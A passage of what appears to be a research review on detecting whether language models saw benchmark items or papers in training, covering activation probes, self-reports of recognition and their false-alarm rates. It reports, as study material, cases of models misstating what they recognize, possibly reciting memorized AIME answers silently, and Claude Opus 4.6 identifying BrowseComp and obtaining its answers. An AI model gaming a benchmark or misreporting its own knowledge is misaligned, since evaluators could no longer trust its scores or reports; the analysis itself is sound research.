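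The probe's score of 0.78 may partly reflect the dates of the texts, as with WikiMIA. The blind baseline doesn't rule this out, because activations may respond to unfamiliar recent events that word frequencies can't reveal. Dai and colleagues quote an AUC of only 0.506 for Min-K%++ on the same benchmark, so either the probe finds a trace missing from the token probabilities, or it detects the age of the text. Running the same probe on a model trained on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, since any remaining separation would have to come from the text. The post-training sets have no such date split, and the probe barely beats guessing on them.

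Small samples are another problem. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Tulu 2 7B, on olympiad mathematics problems and trained probes on 32 members and 32 non-members. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than before the fine-tuning, while plain loss reached 0.61. With so few texts, random guessing often gives AUCs from 0.36 to 0.64, so the probes' failure doesn't show that the activations held no trace of the exposure.

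### Other detectors that look inside the model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built the first probe for pre-training data in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*. They had no texts labelled as training data, so they made some. They gathered texts that the model could not have seen, either published after its release or written by ChatGPT, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half. They trained a probe on the copy's activations to separate the two halves, then applied it to the original model. For each text, they added a question about whether the statement was correct and recorded the activation at the last token.

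The random labels are an advantage because they keep the probe from learning to separate the halves by date. But the two groups of text used to evaluate the probe do differ by date. Liu and colleagues tested it on WikiMIA and on a new benchmark, ArxivMIA, which compares abstracts from an existing training collection with abstracts published later. They also chose the layer and the learning rate on a portion of each benchmark, which could favor settings that respond to age. On WikiMIA, the probe scored up to 0.698, compared with 0.658 for the best other method. On ArxivMIA, the best score was 0.603.

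Their most informative test used a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated during pre-training. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for medical questions inserted once and 0.519 for common-sense questions inserted twice. With 800 test items in each group, guessing would usually give between 0.47 and 0.53, so only the first result is distinguishable from chance. The probe beat plain loss on both sets, but it was too inaccurate to tell whether any individual question had been in the training data.

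*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. Its method, memTrace, uses about 2,000 numbers to summarize how a model processes a text. These include how confident the predictions are at each layer, how widely each token's attention is spread over earlier tokens, and how much the vectors change from one layer to the next. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns from labelled examples which of these numbers indicate that a text was in the training data. On the Wikipedia texts in MIMIR, which come from the training and held-out portions of the Pile, memTrace had an AUC of 0.89 for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. No other method scored above 0.52.

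This result may not show that activations hold a trace that the output lacks. MIMIR has no date split, which counts in the result's favor, but Makhija and colleagues report neither a blind baseline nor a test with shuffled labels. Their results for LLaMA also suggest that something is wrong. Meta trained LLaMA on a different collection, without regard to which texts the Pile had held out, so the MIMIR labels don't describe LLaMA's training data. A method that detects exposure should therefore score about 0.5 on them.

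| MIMIR texts | Pythia 6.9B, trained on the Pile | LLaMA 7B, trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of texts differ in some way that memTrace can detect through any capable model. MIMIR's overlap filter may be one cause, since it applied only to non-members and could have left them slightly unusual. A stricter filter raised the AUC on GitHub code from 0.67 to 0.81 for a Pythia model with just 70 million parameters. Makhija and colleagues attribute this to a clearer boundary between seen and unseen text, but a difference between the texts themselves would produce the same result. Their results on WikiMIA and on BookMIA, a similar set of books, have the usual problem that seen and unseen texts date from different periods.

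*As If We've Met Before* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopyCheck, which measures a model's uncertainty after fine-tuning instead of reading its activations directly. The user assigns the label 1 to 50 books that may have been in the training data and the label 0 to 50 books published after the model's release. The method splits the books into passages, fine-tunes the model to predict the labels, and collects repeated predictions from slightly varied versions of the fine-tuned model. It then sorts the suspected books into two clusters and treats the one with lower uncertainty as seen. Averaging its accuracy on seen books and its accuracy on unseen books gives 90.1% for LLaMA 7B and 91.6% for Llama 2 7B.

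The seen books were all older than the unseen ones, which dated from 2023 or later, and this age difference is enough to explain the result. If 40 of the 50 suspected books are old and 10 are new, then every old book in the fine-tuning data has the label 1, while 50 of the 60 new books have the label 0 and the other 10 have the label 1. A classifier that detected only a book's age would have high confidence on the old books and lower confidence on the new ones, the pattern Li and colleagues attribute to past exposure.

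They tried to rule out an effect of dates by testing arXiv papers from 2023 against members from either 2018 or 2022. Accuracy was about 84% in both cases. This is weak evidence against a gradual drift in style, but members and non-members never came from the same year. The papers came from ArxivMIA, which also takes its members and non-members from different collections, so formatting differences could separate them. A better test would include old books that the model had never trained on.

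Li and colleagues also tested a version of their method for models whose parameters are secret. They asked GPT-3.5 in ten different wordings whether it had seen a passage, and calculated the uncertainty from the probabilities of its answers. On a newer edition of WikiMIA, accuracy was 65% to 69%. Among the longest passages, the method flagged 67 of 93 seen passages and 32 of 93 unseen ones.

### Information in the activations and information the model uses

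A membership probe can't show whether training changed what the activations contain or how the model turns them into predictions. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues stopped predicting membership and measured how much each layer reveals about the next token of the text. They compared three losses, each averaged over the N tokens being predicted:

- L_null is the loss of a constant guess based only on how often each token occurs.
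- L_probe is the loss of a linear probe trained to predict the next token from the activations at layer ℓ.
- L_lens is the loss when the model's own output layer reads the activations at layer ℓ directly, skipping all the layers in between.

The decodable information D and the used information U are the improvements over the constant guess:

$$D(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L_{\text{null}}(y_i) - L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(y_i)\right], \qquad U(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L_{\text{null}}(y_i) - L_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}(y_i)\right]$$

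Here y_i is the correct next token. If the constant guess has a loss of 6.0, the probe 4.0 and the output layer 4.5, then D is 2.0 and U is 1.5. The difference, G = D − U = 0.5, is information that the activations contain but the output layer doesn't yet express. In early layers this gap is large partly because their vectors aren't yet in the format that the output layer expects. Dai and colleagues therefore looked at how training changed each measure, and whether it changed more for members. For a measure X,

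$$\text{DiD}[X](\ell) = \text{average change in } X \text{ for members} - \text{average change in } X \text{ for non-members}$$

This difference-in-differences comparison removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the age of the texts. That matters for the AIME competition problems, one of the two main datasets. Judging by the group sizes of 120 and 30, these problems were split by year. The other dataset, which contains olympiad problems, was split randomly.

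Ordinary fine-tuning on the members' solutions increased both how much information about the solutions the activations contained and how much of it the output layer expressed. Both measures rose more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with each pass through the data.

Detection by reinforcement learning had a different effect. Dai and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned once on the members and applied active reconstruction, Yin and colleagues' method of training a model to rebuild the candidate texts. This made the model worse at predicting the reference solutions, with used information falling by as much as 0.83 per token in the later layers. It fell less for members, with a final-layer difference of 0.18 for AIME and 0.20 for the olympiad problems with ADRA+, the version that uses an initial estimate of membership. A difference of 0.20 means that the correct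 token became about 22% more probable for members relative to non-members. Decodable information hardly differed between the groups. On this evidence, active reconstruction damages the model's predictions of non-members' solutions more than those of members' solutions, and adds little knowledge of the latter.

Two features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain. First, the initial estimate built into ADRA+ may have created some of the gap, and the effect was weaker on the Wikipedia set, where that estimate was no better than guessing. Second, a linear probe trained on a small number of solutions gives only a lower bound on the decodable information, and a better probe might have found a change in what the activations contain.

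To find where the difference arises, Dai and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same text and swapped their activations at one layer. If inserting the trained model's activations into the original model reproduces the difference, the difference has formed by that layer. It formed between layers 8 and 20 for the olympiad problems and after layer 8 for AIME, where the estimate at layer 20 was too imprecise to narrow the range further.

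They also looked for a single direction in the activations that corresponds to membership. After fine-tuning, the average difference between member and non-member activations was very stable across random samples of the texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Adding this direction to the activations at four layers while the model ran raised the detection AUC modestly, to 0.60. This technique resembles the concept-injection experiments used to study whether models can report on their internal states. For active reconstruction, the similarity was only 0.44 to 0.54, so there was no stable direction to add.

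### Contamination that changes behavior but not likelihood

An accidental leak into reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the final answer, is unlike both fine-tuning on a solution and active reconstruction. Dai and colleagues simulated such a leak by mixing 64 competition problems from MATH-500 into a pool of 640 reinforcement-learning prompts for Qwen2-7B, and held out 64 similar problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the reference solutions. The table gives the AUC of plain loss on those solutions.

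| Passes over the members | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.661 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.908 | 0.494 |

After two passes of reinforcement learning, the loss on the members' reference solutions had risen by 0.56 per token, presumably because the model had moved towards its own way of writing solutions. But the loss had risen by almost exactly the same amount for non-members, so it gave no information about which problems had been in training. Decodable and used information also barely differed between the groups.

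The model's answers did differ between members and non-members. Before training, it solved members 14.1% of the time and non-members 13.2% of the time. After training, it solved them 17.0% and 8.8% of the time. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval for the final gap of 0.8 to 15.9. Exposure can therefore inflate a benchmark score while leaving no sign in the likelihood of the reference solutions.

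This result needs replication, since the interval nearly reaches zero. More than half of the growth also came from the drop on non-members, which is surprising because accuracy on the training pool rose from 54.9% to 71.8%. The experiment doesn't rule out an internal trace. Dai and colleagues measured only how well the activations predict the reference solutions, which the model never trained on. A trace might instead show up in the model's own solutions, where Tao and colleagues look for it with their Self-Critique method.

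### Mechanisms that resemble recognition

Researchers have found internal features that respond to whether a model knows the person or thing under discussion. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, or feature, often has a recognizable meaning. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

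Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for one of the two groups. One responded to "Yellow Submarine" as a Beatles song, and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features worked across all four kinds of entity and behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. The unknown-entity feature works partly by reducing how much certain later attention heads attend to the entity's name. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these ones normally retrieve facts about the entity.

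The features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a given entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know, and strengthening the features shifted the answers only slightly. An internal signal can therefore control whether a model refuses a question without enabling the model to report accurately what it knows.

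In 2025 Anthropic described a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads to "I don't know" is active by default, and known-entity features switch it off. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the model often makes things up when the group is switched off by mistake, for instance because a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available.

Dividing entities into known and unknown is also crude. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that the smaller Gemma 2 model could recall some facts but not others about roughly half of the 3,669 entities in their dataset. They trained linear probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recall a particular fact, and the probes reached an AUC of 0.90. But they defined a known fact by the model's own output probabilities, so the probes predicted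 the model's output rather than detecting whether the fact had been in its training data.

Research on memorized text comes closer to recognition of a specific item. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, examined GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages, then compared the 442 passages it completed exactly with 12,422 where it got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

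A few distinctive words often triggered the memorized text. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, made the model's first error in the continuation come 45 tokens earlier. The researchers traced part of the process to one attention head in an early layer, which attends mostly to the rarest tokens in a passage. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify it and retrieve the rest. Memorization extended beyond that head, but it was concentrated enough that retraining 0.1% of the weights removed more of the memorized continuations than retraining all the weights, and did less damage to the model's other continuations.

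Stoehr and colleagues didn't test recognition, though a signature made of rare words would be a plausible basis for it. All their passages came from the training data, so they compared text that the model could recite with text that it had seen but couldn't recite. The head also attends to rare tokens in passages that the model hasn't memorized, so its activity alone doesn't indicate that a passage is familiar. Many of the memorized passages were trademark notices, sign-up forms and web page code, which may differ from other text in ways unrelated to memory.

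None of these mechanisms distinguishes knowing an entity from having seen a particular item. A model can know LeBron James from thousands of texts, so a question about him written yesterday would activate its known-entity feature even though the model had never seen the question. The unknown-entity feature might also be active for a paragraph about an obscure local official that appeared once in the training data. Researchers could separate the two by writing several paragraphs about the same person, using the same facts, and adding a random half of them to the training data. If a feature then responded more strongly to that half, the person's fame couldn't explain the difference.

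## What models say about whether they have seen an item

The simplest way to find out whether a model has seen an item is to ask it. Anyone with a chat window can do this, because it doesn't require token probabilities or activations. But a model's correct claims to have seen items mean little without its false-alarm rate, which is how often it claims to have seen items it hasn't. A useful study therefore includes lures, which are items the model can't have seen because the researchers invented them or because they appeared after its training.

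Psychologists use lures to catch people who exaggerate their knowledge. The Overclaiming Questionnaire, for example, contains invented terms such as "choraline", which sounds like chlorine. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model got a perfect score on this questionnaire twice, and the researchers then stopped using it. However, invented words are easy lures to spot. A model trained on trillions of words has seen nearly every real term many times, so an unfamiliar term is probably fake, whereas an unfamiliar exam question or paper title may well be real.

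### Recognizing papers by title

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested twenty models as peer reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. To find out which papers the models already knew, Guo gave each model a title in a fresh session without web access and asked, "Have you seen a research paper with this exact title before?" The model had to answer true or false, and could also guess the first author, the venue, the year and whether a conference had accepted the paper.

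One test used 60 papers from ICLR 2026 whose decisions were already public (15 each of talks, posters, rejections and withdrawals), 30 current submissions to ICLR 2027 and 20 invented titles. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, recognized 28 of the 60 ICLR 2026 papers and none of the invented titles. The 28 were 10 talks, 8 posters, 6 rejected papers and 4 withdrawn ones, which makes sense if papers that attract more attention appear in more of the training data. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 of the 60 and none of the invented titles.

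The first authors the models named are the best evidence that these reports reflect memory. Opus 5.5 named one for 27 of the papers it recognized and Fable 5.2 for 24, all correctly. A model can sometimes name the right author without remembering the paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models could use the titles and abstracts of papers published after their training to narrow down the likely author from five experts in the field. But Guo's models had no list to choose from, and 51 guesses based on the topic would almost certainly have included some wrong names.

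A model may name a paper's first author correctly without having trained on the paper. Titles and first authors also appear together in reference lists, conference programs and social media posts, and a model could learn the pair from any of these. A correct author is therefore only indirect evidence that a company trained on the full text.

The 20 invented titles are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that falsely recognized 14% of such titles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Suppose 5% of the titles in a collection were in the training data and the model recognized 47% of those, as Opus 5.5 did with the decided papers. Only 15% of its "yes" answers would be right if its false-alarm rate were 14%, compared with 71% if the rate were 1%.

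Current submissions are more realistic lures than invented titles, but a submission is a lure only if it came out after the model's training ended. Opus 5.5 said it recognized 2 of the 30 ICLR 2027 submissions, and Fable 5.2 said it recognized 1. These reports may be true, since some of the submissions had been online for months before Anthropic released either model.

Other models said they recognized at most three of the 60 decided papers: none for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, one each for Gemini 4 Argon and the older Claude Opus 4.6, and three for Gemini 4 Carbon. Their training data may contain fewer of these papers, or the models may have a higher threshold for answering yes. Guo's test can't distinguish these explanations, because outsiders don't know which of the papers were in any model's training data.

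### The same question at the end of a review

Guo also asked about recognition as part of a review task. Each model read a paper without its authors' names, wrote a review and finished with a line of ratings. The last entry on that line was a required true-or-false field for whether the model recognized the paper. The models' claims about recognition were therefore prompted, even though their main task was to review the paper.

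Before the reviews, Guo asked about the papers in separate sessions. Guo used the title question and a second question that told the model to try hard to recall the authors and the main result. The table shows how often two versions of Claude Opus claimed to recognize a paper.

| Model | Separate questions, 40 decided papers | Reviews, 39 decided papers | Reviews, ICLR 2027 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
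| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 19 of 284 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 14 | 0 of 323 |

The 19 claims about ICLR 2027 submissions are the clearest false alarms in the study. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and all 19 papers first appeared on arXiv three to nine months later. A few of the claims could still be true, because ICLR puts submissions online and authors often revise and resubmit rejected papers the next year, but this is unlikely to explain all 19. If none of the 284 papers was in the training data, the false-alarm rate is 6.7%.

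The 11 claims about decided papers are harder to judge. A whole paper contains many more cues than a title, so a model might recognize the text even if it didn't recognize the title. But the ICLR 2026 papers went online only a few months before the release of Opus 4.6, perhaps too late for its training data, and the model clearly makes such claims about papers it can't have seen. Even if all 11 claims were true, the model would have a hit rate of 28% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. At those rates, if 5% of a set of papers had been in the training data, only 18% of the model's claims to have seen a paper would be correct.

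Opus 5.5 did much better. It never claimed to recognize a paper in 323 reviews of current submissions, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. At that rate, about two thirds or more of its "recognized" entries would be right in the same example. Its "not recognized" entries are less reliable. In the separate sessions it had flagged 24 of the 40 decided papers, and it gave the correct first author all 22 times it named one. Yet it declared that it recognized only 14 in its reviews, so it must have marked as unrecognized at least nine papers that it had recognized by title or recalled earlier.

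Opus 4.6's claims also went together with favorable reviews. It gave an accepting score to all 11 decided papers it claimed to recognize, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. To see how unusual this was, Guo took the share of papers the model accepted among those it did not claim to recognize, separately for each kind of decision. The 11 papers were four talks, three posters, three rejected papers with fairly good human scores and one withdrawal, so the expected number of acceptances was

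$$4\cdot\frac{3}{4} + 3\cdot\frac{2}{5} + 3\cdot\frac{1}{5} + 1\cdot\frac{2}{6} \approx 5.1$$

Guo puts the chance of 11 acceptances at about 6 in 10,000, allowing for the uncertainty in these rates, which come from four to eight papers each. Memory of the decisions can't explain the result, since four of the 11 papers had not been accepted. Apparent familiarity with a paper may have led the model to rate it more favorably, or a favorable judgment may have made the paper seem more familiar. The format fits the second explanation, because the model writes its rating before the recognition field, though it may have arrived at both earlier, while reasoning.

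The pattern is weaker in the other data. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 15 of the 19 later papers it claimed to recognize. At its usual rate of 62% on randomly chosen submissions, it would have accepted about 12, and chance could easily produce that difference. Opus 5.5 accepted 5 of the 14 papers it claimed to recognize, exactly the number expected.

### How the wording changes the answer

Guo's two ways of asking differed in both the question and what the model read. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) compares five kinds of prompt on the same papers. The researchers were training models to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, and they wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 already remembered the decisions. They asked it about 93 papers from ICLR 2025 and 107 from ICLR 2026. Its training data ended in December 2025, after the ICLR 2025 decisions but before the 2026 ones, so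 any claim to remember a 2026 decision had to be false.

| What the model got | Claims to remember, ICLR 2025 | Claims to remember, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 7% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 4% |
| Title and abstract, with multiple-choice answers | 33% | 0% |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 25% |
| A prompt phrased as if the model could look up the outcome | 44% | 25% |

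GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to remember items between 0% and 25% of the time depending on the prompt, so a single false-alarm rate means little without the exact question. Adding the abstract to the title reduced claims to remember, although it gave the model more to recognize. The multiple-choice version, which offered "accept", "reject" and a third option, separated the two years best.

GPT-5.5 claimed memories more often for 2025 under every wording, so its answers weren't random. But the decisions it claimed to remember were not reliably correct. When it claimed a memory for ICLR, it answered "accept" 65% of the time, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Konan and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes many of the papers without remembering the decisions on them.

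That is plausible, but the difference between the years is an imperfect measure of recognition. Most ICLR 2026 submissions were online before December 2025, so the training data may have included the papers but not the decisions. A model could also judge from the topic that a paper is recent and deny remembering it for that reason.

The results for a second collection, of papers posted on arXiv, are more consistent with memory of decisions. For papers from 2024, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember between 44% and 73% of the decisions, depending on the wording, and between 66% and 83% of those claims were right. A tendency to answer "accept" could produce such figures if most of the papers had been accepted, and Konan and colleagues give a balanced accuracy only for ICLR. Recognition did not help GPT-5.5 predict decisions in their main experiment. Its accuracy was 58% on the ICLR papers it had claimed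 to remember under at least one wording and 65% on the rest. For the arXiv papers, the corresponding figures were 67% and 66%.

They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same questions. Its training data ended in January 2025, which by their estimate was before the ICLR decisions for both 2025 and 2026. Under any wording, it said it remembered at most one of the 26 ICLR 2025 decisions (4%) and none of the 2026 decisions.

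### Asking for details

A researcher can test a claim of recognition by asking for something that only a model with some memory of the item would know. In Guo's study, for example, the first authors given were correct. The details were wrong in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyze the data from 180 published studies and used a separate memory test to see whether it might already know the results.

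In that test, the model got the reference for a paper and one of its claims, but no data. It had to answer "yes", "uncertain" or "no" to whether it knew the paper from its training data. If it answered "yes", it had to describe the finding, give the direction of the effect and report the main test statistic with the sample size. Holtdirk and colleagues converted the statistic into Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, and compared the result with the published value.

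Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published value. The studies appeared in journals between 2009 and 2018, so many were probably in the training data in some form. If so, 14 claims would be a low hit rate. Holtdirk and colleagues included no unseen papers, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

The wrong effect sizes don't show that the 14 claims were false. A psychologist may remember a paper and its main finding but not its test statistic, and the statistic may not appear in the abstract, the part of a paper that other websites copy most often. Holtdirk and colleagues also asked for the finding and its direction, and scoring those answers would have been a fairer check. The model could write "unknown" for any entry, and the reported results don't include how many of the 14 answers contained a number.

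A correct detail that is hard to guess is therefore good evidence for a model's claim to have seen an item, while a wrong detail is only weak evidence against it. Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign that the model had copied remembered results, but they note that earlier exposure to a study could still help it understand the task or write suitable analysis code.

Konan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to continue a paper's abstract from its title. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Neither model averaged above 0.005 in any year. That is suspiciously low, because even two unrelated abstracts share enough words like "the", "we" and "of" to score much higher. The models probably declined to write an abstract, in which case the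 test shows little about what they could have reproduced.

### Rankings instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no question requires the model to apply some threshold for how familiar an item must be to count as seen. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method called Familiarity Ranking in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave a model the title of a paper or Wikipedia article and had it rank three short passages by how likely they were to appear in that work: an original passage from the work, a paraphrase of that passage and a passage from somewhere else. If the model ranked the passages in that order, the researchers classified the original as seen in training.

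The study used about 100 arXiv papers from late 2020 and 100 from November 2024 to April 2025, and about 200 Wikipedia articles, each in a 2020 and a 2025 version, on the assumption that the old texts were in the training data and the new ones were not. All six models tested are now old. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | arXiv: old / new | Wikipedia: old / new |
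|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 / 34 | 53 / 48 |
| GPT-4o | 46 / 32 | 39 / 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42 / 43 | 40 / 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 / 39 | 36 / 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 / 23 | 20 / 18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17 / 23 | 19 / 21 |

The AUC of a method that gives only yes or no answers is (1 + h − f)/2, where h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it ranges from 0.47 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On arXiv papers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gaps of 14 and 13 points between the two rates, but chance could explain these gaps, since there were only about 100 papers in each group and twelve comparisons in all.

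The more capable models had higher hit rates and higher false-alarm rates, and the task's design can explain both. Three passages have six possible orders, so a model that guesses is right 17% of the time, about as often as Mixtral. A model that can spot the passage on the wrong subject has two orders left, so guessing between them makes it right 50% of the time, roughly as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model could get either result without remembering the text. When Janicki and colleagues had the models score each passage from 0 to 10 instead, the original and the paraphrase usually both got 8 to 10 and the unrelated passage 0 to 3, so the models seem to have judged the passages by subject.

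These results are only weak evidence about direct reports, because the prompt never asks whether the model has seen the passage. The labels are also uncertain, since some of the old papers may not have been in the training data, and a passage from the 2025 version of a Wikipedia article may have been there unchanged for years. Tests that ask a model to pick the original from several paraphrases may not show whether it has seen the passage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked correctly for 92% of the old arXiv papers but also for 82% of those published after its training data ended.

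*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) ranks names, including those of people and projects, by how well models say they recognize them. Models compared two names at a time and chose the one they recognized better, and the researchers combined these choices into a scale for each model. They also measured recognition from the models' behavior. Across the whole panel of models, the self-reports and the behavioral measure put the names in a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.83.

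An individual model's self-reports were much less informative. Among the names it demonstrably knew, a model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the panel knew each name, but at about 0 with the model's own measured record. Models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, but this is easier than answering yes or no about a single name, because the model only has to find the invented name less familiar than the other.

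### Recognition without being asked

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they sometimes mention where a question seems to come from. They may also recall something nobody asked about, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

To count such remarks, researchers need a rule for what qualifies. The grading instructions in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguish between believing that the question comes from, or resembles, a test, exam or benchmark and believing that someone is currently testing the model. The model has reason to hold only the first belief when a student pastes in an old exam question for help, and only the second when a researcher tests it with a casual, newly written request. The grader may not infer the first belief just because the question looks artificial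 or contains the word "test".

Even this category is broader than recognition of an item. It includes statements like "this looks like a competition problem", which a model can make without remembering the problem, and statements that name the benchmark. A model could name the benchmark because it remembers the exact question or because it knows the benchmark's general style. A detail that the question doesn't contain, such as its number in the original contest, would be better evidence of recognition.

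Models may also use a remembered answer without mentioning it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a possible case involving the AIME mathematics competition. On a low reasoning setting, a Claude Sonnet model correctly answered two problems from the 2025 contest with about 10 tokens of output each, too few to contain hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, which took place after the model's documented training cutoff, although the visible reply was again a short answer.

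AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two lucky guesses are very unlikely. The model may have memorized the answers, but the two 2025 problems may also have been easy enough to solve without written steps. Problems in the same position can differ in difficulty, and two are too few to average out the difference. Changing the numbers in the 2025 problems would be a simple test. The model would have to be solving them if it still answered correctly in 10 tokens, and reciting if it gave the original answers.

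### Identifying a benchmark without remembering the question

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark…* (2026), the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the test and obtained the answers.

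A model's ability to name the benchmark a question comes from is sometimes easy to mistake for evidence of contamination. A model can learn from papers and articles that BrowseComp exists and what its questions are like, then attribute a question to BrowseComp by its form. It could name the benchmark correctly and truthfully say that it hadn't seen the question before. A model may also have seen a question but be unable to name the benchmark, if the question reached the training data on a web page that didn't mention it.

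Unintended solutions had little effect on Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic updated the model's documentation after an improved check flagged 11 of them in the multi-agent version of the test. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These figures count unintended solutions of any kind, so they don't measure how often the model identified the benchmark.

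To separate the two abilities, researchers would need questions that the benchmark's creators wrote at the same time and in the same style as the released ones but never released. A model that relies on style should attribute both sets to the benchmark equally often. A model that remembers particular questions should claim to have seen only the released ones, provided that it doesn't claim to have seen a question just because it recognizes the source.

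## Whether the report draws on the model's own memory

A model that correctly says it has seen a paper may be relying on a trace that training left. It may instead be inferring that a well-known paper from a few years ago was probably in its training data, as anyone who knew the model's release date could. Both methods can give accurate answers about famous old texts, but only the trace can help when a text is obscure or when just one of two similar texts was in the data.

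### Comparing the model with an outsider

Privileged access is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer couldn't get from the same text. To test for it, a researcher could show the same items to the model in question, A, and to a second model, B, and ask both which items were in A's training data:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{AUC}(A \text{ judging } A) - \text{AUC}(B \text{ judging } A)$$

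Suppose A scores 0.75 on a mixture of old and new articles and B scores 0.74. Nearly all of A's success could then come from dates and topics rather than memory.

B has usually trained on much of the same web text as A, so if B remembers an article, it can guess that A saw it too. A's self-advantage can therefore be near zero even if A used its memory. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin flip decides which of two matched articles goes into A's training data, an outsider with only the texts can do no better than 0.5, and any consistent success by A must come from the trace left by training. Banaei and colleagues used this design with pairs of inserted and left-out documents, but they compared losses instead of asking the model.

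A model could pass this test crudely by answering "seen" whenever a text is easy to predict. Its answer would depend on the trace, but it would also wrongly answer "seen" for new texts that are predictable.

The best-known experiments on privileged access study things such as a model's behavior, its token probabilities or changes to its activations. They don't test whether a model can recognize items from its training, so they bear on that question only by analogy.

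### Predicting and describing their own behavior

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. The researchers asked a model, for example, what the second character of its reply to a prompt would be, then ran the prompt to check. Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behavior. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

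In a second experiment, the researchers changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behavior.

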